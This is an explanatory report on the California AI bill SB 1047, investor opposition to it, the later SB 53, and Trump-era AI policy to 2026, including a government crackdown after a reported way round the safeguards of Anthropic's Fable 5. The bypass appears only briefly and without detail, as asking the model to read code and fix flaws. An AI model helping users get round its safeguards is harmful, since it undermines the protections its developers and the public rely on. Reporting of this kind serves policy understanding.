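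On 6 August, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press calls the "godmother of AI", criticised the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024). Her two main objections were that developers can't foresee every misuse of a model and that the shutdown rule would hurt open-source AI, according to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*. a16z was one of three lead investors in her start-up, World Labs, which raised $230 million in its first funding, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. The note at the top of her article introduced her only as a computer scientist. It should have mentioned the investment, but the investment doesn't make her wrong, and her worry about the shutdown rule had some basis in the bill's text at the time.

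Democrats in Congress joined the opposition that month. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee, 2024). A week later she and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener hoped to win Pelosi's seat in Congress and that her daughter might want it too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, was surprised that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). Not all of this opposition can be credited to the investors, because Lofgren had worked on AI legislation for years.

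The largest AI companies mostly opposed the bill too. OpenAI wrote on 21 August that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised any provision of the bill, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Google and Meta had also written to object, and Meta was especially worried about open-weight models. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if it was amended. After legislators made many of the amendments it wanted, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill outright.

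The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta counts against the argument about Baptists and bootleggers. If the bill would have protected large companies from competition, they should have wanted it. They may have preferred no rule to one that also hurt their rivals, but then they weren't behaving as bootleggers. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener from the firm's chief legal officer, says both that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech" and that nearly every major AI developer was pushing back against it.

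### Could founders have gone to prison?

Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false under every version of the bill, including the one current when Y Combinator published the letter.

The June text made it a crime to lie in certain statements to the state. Perjury in California requires stating something as true while knowing it is false, so a founder who believed her model was safe and turned out to be wrong would not have committed a crime.

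a16z chose its words more carefully at first. Its interviewer said the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases", which was true but left out that the cases involved deliberate lies. Midha then talked about founders risking "jail time" because of what other people did with their models, which was as wrong as Y Combinator's version.

By August, Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument, this one against the bill's perjury clause. Executives would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody knew how to measure, and might fear that a prosecutor would later call a bad estimate a lie. The firm predicted that lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable danger, which would make the statements useless. That seems quite likely, even if hardly anyone would have gone to prison. Legislators removed the clause later that month.

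The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade group, apparently relied on an old version of the bill. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), dated 6 August, it objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, a phrase that legislators had removed by June.

### Would the bill have applied to start-ups?

In February, start-ups had good reason to fear the bill. The original version had no cost threshold, so cheaper computing would soon have brought small companies under it. It also applied to models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. By 5 June legislators had added the $100 million threshold, which left most start-ups with little to fear.

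Midha thought the new threshold left basic questions open, such as whether researchers' salaries counted towards the $100 million. They didn't, because the bill counted only computing power. His interviewer suggested that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have exceeded the bill's computing limit, which confuses a computer's speed with the total work it does. The G4 could do about a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about 3 billion years to reach the limit of 10^26 operations.

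In an August letter, Andreessen Horowitz made the more serious claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the duties fell on developers, and someone who modified a model became its developer only above the fine-tuning threshold. The firm was right that this threshold had no minimum cost at the time, but wrong to ignore the minimum computation, which it quoted a paragraph later. The firm also wrote that three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. Their developers had trained them from scratch, so that threshold did not apply to them.

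A hypothetical start-up has $2 million to fine-tune an open-weight model that cost its original developer $150 million and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. In this example, a leading AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

1. The start-up can rent 2,000,000 ÷ 2.50 = 800,000 chip-hours.
2. Each chip-hour provides 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so the whole budget buys about 1.2 × 10^24.
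3. That is about 4% of the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25, and the $2 million is a fifth of the $10 million minimum. The start-up would have to exceed both, and it exceeds neither.

So the start-up would not have to write a protocol or pay an auditor, and the same is true under the February and June versions. At these prices it would have to spend about $52 million to reach the threshold. If computing became thirty times cheaper, its $2 million would be enough, and the June version would then apply to it. Legislators removed that problem in August by adding a $10 million minimum.

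Wiener was also too absolute when he said that start-ups weren't covered. The bill had no exemption for them, and a start-up that spent more than $100 million on a single large training run would have had the same duties as Google. a16z pointed out that several of its companies had raised well over $100 million. Raising that much isn't the same as spending it on one model, but a few start-ups clearly intended to, such as xAI, which most people wouldn't think of as "Little Tech".

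### Would it have banned open weights?

Y Combinator said the shutdown rule "could function as a de facto ban" on open-source AI. Developers can't recall downloaded weights, so a duty to switch off every copy would have ruled out publishing them.

Wiener replied that he had never meant the shutdown rule to apply to copies outside the developer's control, but he had drafted it poorly. The February text covered all copies in the possession of "a person", without saying who. The June text limited the rule for derivatives, which included unmodified copies, to those the developer controlled, but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Andreessen Horowitz noticed this ambiguity, and Li published her article while it remained. Legislators fixed it in August, so the final bill did not require a shutdown switch in models that other people had downloaded.

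The duty of reasonable care might still have stopped some releases. Brookings pointed out that someone could strip the safeguards from the best open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Developers therefore can't rely on an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, so publishing one is reasonable only if it would be fairly harmless without safeguards. The models of 2024 probably met that standard, at least by the bill's definition of critical harm, but a later model that could really help someone build a biological weapon would not. The bill's supporters wanted to prevent that kind of release, but an investor in open-weight companies could see the duty as a ban that would take effect later.

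### Better objections

The hardest problem was that a developer had to consider the risks from copies of its model that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strongly supported the bill but doubted that developers could do this. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that amount, was enough to change a model's behaviour. Yet the original developer would stay responsible until someone had added computation equal to nearly a third of the original training. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complained of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training" in Chamber of Progress' collection of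 objections, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

Developers wouldn't automatically have been liable under the final bill, because those who had taken reasonable care would have broken no rule. But in 2024 nobody knew how much testing of possible modifications a court would consider reasonable. Mark Lemley, a law professor, thought compliance would be a significant burden for open-source companies even after the amendments (Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*).

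The legislators also seem to have made a mistake when they added the $10 million minimum. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than that. Read literally, neither the original developer nor the start-up with $2 million would be responsible for the start-up's version, unless somebody combined it with other software. The legislators almost certainly meant the original developer to stay responsible. As written, the bill might not have covered the cheap removal of safeguards, one of its supporters' greatest fears.

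Size was also a crude way to choose which models to regulate. The committee admitted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous and that one trained with 10^26 might be harmless. Starting in 2027, regulators could have lowered the threshold for operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to the best American models. DeepSeek said the main training run behind it cost less than $6 million. So the critics were right that cost is a poor guide to capability, but the natural remedy is to regulate some cheaper models too, which a16z didn't want.

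The two sides also disagreed about liability. Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who argued most publicly against the bill, called it the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals in the country because it made developers liable. Wiener answered that people could already sue a developer whose carelessness hurt them. The firm replied that contracts usually prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses. That is true but mostly irrelevant, because the victims of a chemical attack would suffer more than financial losses and would have signed no contract with the developer.

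But Wiener understated what his bill added. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. At that time, the bill also allowed action against an imminent threat and, according to Brookings, against careless practices before any harm occurred. He also said that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so developers couldn't avoid it by leaving the state. As a16z noticed, the text contains no such provision, and courts generally presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders.

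### Votes and polls

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voting for it in the Assembly. Senate "no" votes rose from one to nine even though legislators had weakened the bill in between, which suggests that the campaign changed a few minds, but far too few to stop the bill from passing. Overriding the veto would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

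Polls gave contradictory results because the pollsters asked very different questions. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59% support in July and 70% in late August. It described a law that would require safety tests and make companies liable if they caused a catastrophe after failing to take appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against. It told people that the bill would create a new regulatory agency, that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not following orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state.

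The first question is one-sided because it mentions no costs. The second is worse because it is also inaccurate. The bill allowed penalties of tens of millions of dollars only for models that had cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune, and no small start-up was building one. Californians probably liked the idea of safety testing, but few can have known much about this bill.

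### Why did Newsom veto it?

Newsom's main objection was to regulating models by size. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting, and so put strict rules on even basic uses of a large model. His complaints that the bill covered too few models and too many uses are compatible if rules should depend on how people use AI, which was close to a16z's position. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom asked a group led by Li to help design new rules.

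Newsom didn't adopt the rest of the investors' case. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be justified, and he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month. He didn't say that founders might go to prison or that the bill would ban open weights, but at a conference twelve days before the veto he had expressed concern about a chilling effect, particularly on open source.

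The investors thought they had mattered. In December, Casado admitted that as a venture capitalist he was biased and "should not drive the conversation", but said that in this case "I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). He hoped that academics and engineers would advise lawmakers in future. Casado had some reason to exaggerate his influence, though the claim was unflattering to him.

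Newsom might have vetoed the bill anyway. He had warned in May, before most of the campaign, that too much regulation could endanger California's lead in AI, and he vetoes roughly one bill in six. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Pelosi would probably have opposed the bill without help from a16z, and a governor with national ambitions had good reason to listen to Pelosi.

The campaign's clearest effect was on the bill's text. Brookings thought that misrepresentations probably helped bring about amendments that removed the "reasonable assurance" standard and the perjury clause, among other changes. The investors also made the bill famous and gave Newsom respectable allies if he wanted to reject it. They probably made the veto easier, but there is no good way to tell whether he would have signed the bill without their opposition.

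### The narrower law of 2025

*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) advised supporters of regulation to learn from the defeat and tailor their next attempt. In June 2025, Newsom's expert group, led by Li and two other academics, recommended that the state concentrate on transparency, outside evidence and protection for whistle-blowers. Wiener tailored his next attempt to these recommendations by rewriting another of his bills, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

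SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with one based on the company's revenue. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and report their assessments of risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model. Developers of both sizes must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. New York's similar RAISE Act followed in December.

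In SB 53, Wiener gave up SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The act imposes no general duty of reasonable care on developers, although ordinary negligence law still applies. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation on a $150 million model. A company could in principle comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak safety plan and following it. But outsiders can criticise the published plan, and the company breaks the law if it doesn't follow it.

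Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and Meta called it a positive step. The bill's revenue threshold removed most of the complaint about start-ups, and Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, acknowledged that some provisions took start-ups' needs into account. But he objected that California was regulating how companies develop AI. He thought the greatest danger was the precedent of states governing a national market, and he wanted Congress to set the rules.

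## What did the investors get from the Trump administration?

In the first year of Trump's second term, the investors got much of what they wanted, though not the federal law they hoped would override state AI rules. But in June 2026, Trump's officials forced an American company to withdraw its best AI models, which Biden had never done.

| What the investors wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
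| Freedom to publish open-weight models | The administration's AI Action Plan encouraged it in July 2025 |
| An end to the SEC's crypto lawsuits | The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 |
| Action on debanking | In August 2025 Trump told regulators to pursue banks that drop customers over politics |
| No tax on unrealised gains | Congress passed none, and carried interest kept its lower rate |
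| Easier sales of start-ups | Khan left, but her successor kept her merger guidelines |
| A federal law overriding state AI laws | Congress had passed none by early December 2026 |

Trump made little difference on some of these issues. Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains had little chance of passing, and his AI order had required so little that repealing it changed little. Trump also kept the government's AI testing office, which Biden had set up as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

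Some of Trump's policies hurt start-ups. In September 2025 he put a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled foreign workers. Large companies can afford this fee more easily than start-ups can.

### Investors in government

Sacks served as Trump's AI and crypto adviser from January 2025 as a special government employee, a status that limits people to 130 days of work a year. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks stepped down in late March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump named Andreessen to the same council that month.

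In December 2024, Trump named Sriram Krishnan, the a16z partner who had started the "Build" chat group, as the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* described Krishnan and Sacks as key architects of the administration's AI agenda and reported that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month.

Michael Kratsios has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy since the Senate confirmed him in March 2025. He had been chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, a technology official in Trump's first term and an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. Scott Kupor, a16z's managing partner, took over the Office of Personnel Management in July 2025, but that agency manages the federal workforce and has little to do with AI policy.

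People from the investors' circle held the main White House jobs on AI for more than a year. But by June 2026, Axios was describing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leading figures on AI. Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, was reportedly continuing Sacks and Krishnan's work inside the White House.

### Sacks's investments

A federal criminal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. Their employer can waive the ban if it decides that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. According to the crypto waiver, he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, including at least $85 million of his own.

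In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His disclosures classified 438 of his investments as software or hardware, even though the companies advertised themselves as AI businesses. The newspaper also found that the waivers didn't state the remaining value of his holdings.

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his lawyers accused the reporters of ignoring answers that disproved their claims. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that public service had cost him money.

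The figure of 449 probably makes the conflict look bigger than it was, because by 2025 nearly every software company called itself an AI company, and many of these stakes must have been small. But the missing values are a problem, because nobody outside the government can check whether Sacks's interests were small enough to justify a waiver. He favoured faster data-centre construction and fewer limits on chip exports, which would help much of the AI industry, so he could benefit without doing a favour for any particular company. But he had held similar views before he took the job, and the reporting doesn't show that he changed a policy to make money.

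### The AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan. GZERO Media's *Inside the fight to shape Trump’s AI policy* reports that the White House received thousands of recommendations, from technology companies that wanted lighter rules and civil society groups that warned of AI's dangers. Sacks and Kratsios published the plan on 23 July 2025 with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

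The plan encouraged open-weight models and tried to make computing power easier for start-ups and universities to obtain. It also promised faster permits for data centres and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. These measures were close to the positions a16z had taken in public. *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) said that ethics and safety had been left behind.

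That is true of ethics, but the plan did address safety. It directed CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and called for research into how models work and how to control them. But it imposed no requirements on developers, and an action plan can't give an agency staff or money. Less than a year later, the White House had to assess a dangerous model in a hurry.

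### The fight over state laws

Because Congress had passed no general AI law, repealing Biden's order left the states as the main regulators. The investors and many AI companies wanted preemption. Republicans in Congress and then Trump tried several ways to get it:

1. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill set no federal safety rules in their place.
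2. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if every provision mainly concerns money. So Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband funding.
3. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. She abandoned the deal a day later.
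4. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.
5. In the autumn Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed.
6. On 11 December Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

The 99–1 vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because even Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear that it would lose. But Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to preemption, so the issue did divide Trump's party. The 2025 proposal was also unusually hard to defend because it offered nothing in exchange for the state laws it would have suspended.

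A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump tried indirect methods in December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. He also asked two federal agencies to consider national standards that might override state ones, and told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress that would leave state child safety laws alone.

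A 2023 Supreme Court ruling was a serious obstacle to the lawsuits. The main argument against state AI laws is that they burden trade between the states, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. But in that ruling the Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers outside California. States that require safety reports from AI companies can rely on the same ruling.

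Trump administration officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety and transparency bills, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a federal law overriding burdensome state rules without creating a new AI regulator. By June, with the midterms approaching, Axios described Congress as "frozen" on AI.

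The leading proposals at the end of 2026 were nearly the opposite of what the investors had wanted. The AI policy publication Transformer described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Transformer mentioned a Republican backer for only one, and none had become law. California's SB 53, meanwhile, had been in force since January.

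### What regulation would a16z accept?

Shortly after Trump's December order, a16z published its own plan for a federal AI law. The firm wanted existing criminal, consumer and civil rights law to apply to harmful uses of AI, along with new protections for children. It also accepted two kinds of rule about the models themselves:

- developers would publish basic facts about a model, such as who made it, when they released it and what it is for;
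- the federal government would test models for serious cyber and national security dangers.

States could still police harmful uses within their borders, but only the federal government could regulate how companies develop AI.

a16z supports some AI regulation, though its critics sometimes suggest it opposes all of it. But a developer could satisfy the transparency rule it proposes without the plan for catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 requires. If Congress adopted a16z's proposal, many companies would have fewer safety duties than they now have in California.

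a16z's best argument is that fifty sets of rules are much harder for a start-up to follow than one. This applies well to laws such as Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems, which covered fairly small companies, but poorly to SB 53, which exempts start-ups from most of its duties. A federal law could override laws like Colorado's and keep those like SB 53, but a16z objects to any state regulating AI development at all.

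### How Trump's officials came to block a model

In early December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described Trump as betting his presidency on expanding AI quickly and with little regulation. His first serious clash with an AI company came less than three months later. Anthropic didn't want the Pentagon to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", as Techdirt's *AI Bros Wanted Trump* (2026) recounts. In March 2026, federal judge Rita Lin called the reasoning behind the label "Orwellian".

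In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Officials worried about cyberattacks, especially on banks. They blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access and began drafting an executive order under which developers could voluntarily submit new models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported the order, according to Kahn.

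Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose the plan, but on the day of the signing he phoned Trump and argued that voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Kahn reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made similar calls, though Musk says he spoke to Trump only after the decision. Trump postponed the signing when company executives were already travelling to the ceremony.

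He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It let the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch if the developer agreed, according to Fortune (2026). Officials still had to decide how the reviews would work.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public on 9 June. The company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to The New Guard, a newsletter summarising reports by Axios and the *Wall Street Journal*. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around the safeguards.

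Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reconstructed what happened next, mainly from anonymous officials' accounts. Over three calls on 12 June, Bessent, Lutnick and others urged Dario Amodei to withdraw Fable. Amodei argued that the bypass worked only for a specific task. The officials didn't accept this, because they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and thought they had proof.

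Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

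Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic wrote that it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said this had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read a report on the bypass at Anthropic's request, also thought the danger was significantly overblown, according to the blog post *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026). The government published no evidence, so outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

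The legal basis for the controls was also unclear. Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, described them as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thought they were "facially plausible" and could create "a de facto licensing regime", according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*.

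Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Kratsios's office was one of two that made the request. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

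| Measure | What it asked of companies | Could officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report on models above a published compute threshold | No |
| Trump's order, 2 June 2026 | Offer new models for review, if they wished | No |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Cut off all foreigners from two named models | Yes |
| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | Launch only to approved organisations | Not formally, but OpenAI complied |

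OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it had good reason to agree because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

The restrictions didn't last long. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July, according to the German broadcaster DW. In early August the administration said it had finished its review framework but didn't publish it.

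### Was this worse than Biden?

In 2024, Andreessen feared that Biden's officials would decide which AI companies could operate. Trump's officials later decided, without publishing a rule, who could use two companies' best models.

Politico reported in late June that people in the AI industry were unhappy, but two summaries of its article disagree about who compared Trump's approach unfavorably with Biden's. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) says that executives at frontier AI companies considered Trump's approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) attributes the comparison to Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser with an obvious interest in making it. Both summaries say the industry wanted a formal process. One policy adviser told Politico that companies were "walking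 on eggshells" and hesitated to ask for answers in case the White House punished them.

The critics are right on the narrow comparison. Biden's administration did publish a rule in January 2025 requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open weights and didn't stop foreigners from using a model online. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule four months later. But Trump's controls lasted 18 days and affected very few models, whereas Biden's reporting rules were meant to be permanent. Khan's claim that the result was "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" seems exaggerated.

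### How Andreessen and Sacks responded

Andreessen responded with a long satirical post on X. In one half he mocked regulation for crushing garage start-ups, and in the other he ironically praised the huge compliance industry it would create. Coinlive, relaying a report by the crypto news site Odaily, noted that he reached no single conclusion. The post was much milder than his attacks on Biden, who had done less to restrict AI models.

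Sacks defended the controls in a post on 13 June, quoted in ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026). He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that "Dario refused". He argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and so couldn't dismiss a hole in its safeguards as minor. He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and denied that the controls had any connection with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

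Three weeks after opposing voluntary testing because it might turn into licensing, Sacks supported an order that worked like a licence. He could answer that officials were reacting to a specific flaw in a released model rather than making every developer wait for approval. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't cover GPT-5.6, which officials restricted before its release.

His argument about Anthropic's inconsistency is only partly fair. Anthropic had asked for a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", so it was consistent in objecting to a sudden letter with no technical details. But a company that says its model is too dangerous for general release should expect the government to take a reported hole in the model's safeguards seriously.

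On the 19 June episode of the *All-In* podcast, the hosts blamed warnings about AI risk for enabling regulatory capture by large companies, and they favoured industry self-regulation, according to Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026). In this case, however, a large company had lost the use of its own best product.

### Why did it happen?

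Critics of the investors think opposition to formal rules led to improvised ones. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes a source who thought the export controls might have been avoided if government and industry had already agreed on how to judge the severity of a bypass. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule and took 16 months to order even a voluntary review. Khan told Politico that officials hadn't hired the experts they needed because they had dismissed the risks.

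The long gap before May did much more than Sacks's phone call that month to leave the framework unfinished when Anthropic released Fable. The call delayed the order by 12 days, and officials then needed about two months to finish the framework. If Trump had signed on 21 May and the work had taken as long, the framework would still have been unfinished at Fable's release.

In the July 2024 podcast quoted by Techdirt, Horowitz had recommended waiting: "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them". Mythos was arguably such a thing. But waiting means that officials have to write the rules in an emergency, when they have little time to consult anyone and companies can't plan ahead.

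Opponents of AI safety regulation blame Anthropic instead. The Washington Examiner opinion column *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accuses the company of "begging" for government intervention out of self-interest. It cites a Trump official who told Politico, roughly, that a company can't tell everyone its product might destroy the world and then expect to be left alone. The column also wrongly describes OpenAI's limited launch as an export control.

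Anthropic's warnings probably made officials more nervous, but officials also had reasons for concern that didn't depend on the company's publicity. Jassy, whose company is a major investor in Anthropic, reported the bypass, and the British government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos. Self-interest is also a weak explanation for a campaign that left Anthropic without its best product for more than two weeks.

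Some people suspected retaliation, since the same administration had already tried to punish Anthropic in February. Kahn noted that officials hadn't watched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely as Mythos, although the two were similar. The request to OpenAI in June counts against this theory, but OpenAI got a gradual launch, while Anthropic reportedly got about 90 minutes to propose a solution.

Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters. In May, Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 other loyalists asked him to require testing and approval of powerful models. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute has an interest in that result, but Kahn reports that other polls also found that most Republicans were fearful about AI.

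The most likely explanation combines several of these. Mythos was a real security concern, and any administration would have felt pressure to respond. Because there were no agreed rules, the response was sudden and secretive, and bad relations with Anthropic probably made it harsher. The investors can fairly be blamed for helping to prevent such rules, but not for the security concern.

### From summer to autumn

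The controls didn't change Sacks's mind about regulation. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences, according to Fortune (2026). In September he agreed with Trump, who had just called fears of AI a hoax. Repeating the bootlegger argument, he also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had prompted new calls for AI legislation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

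Trump changed direction soon afterwards. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. In May the intelligence agencies had been competing with the Commerce Department for control of AI testing. By October, the investor who had once been Trump's AI czar was an outside adviser.

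## How did the change affect American policy on international AI agreements?

Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley declaration and sponsored the first United Nations resolution on AI, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Trump's officials said they "totally reject" global governance of AI, though by late 2026 they were discussing the dangers of AI with China. The investors may have contributed to the rejection of global governance, but they had said very little about international agreements.

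### What the investors said

a16z's founders have written about other countries mostly as competitors. In their July 2024 agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz wanted the government to back American technology companies "against a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". The European Union had just adopted its AI Act, which puts extra safety duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. But Andreessen and Horowitz didn't discuss the act, and they didn't mention treaties or the United Nations either. The nearest Andreessen came to an argument about global governance was his remark in 2023 that stopping the spread of AI would take something like a world government.

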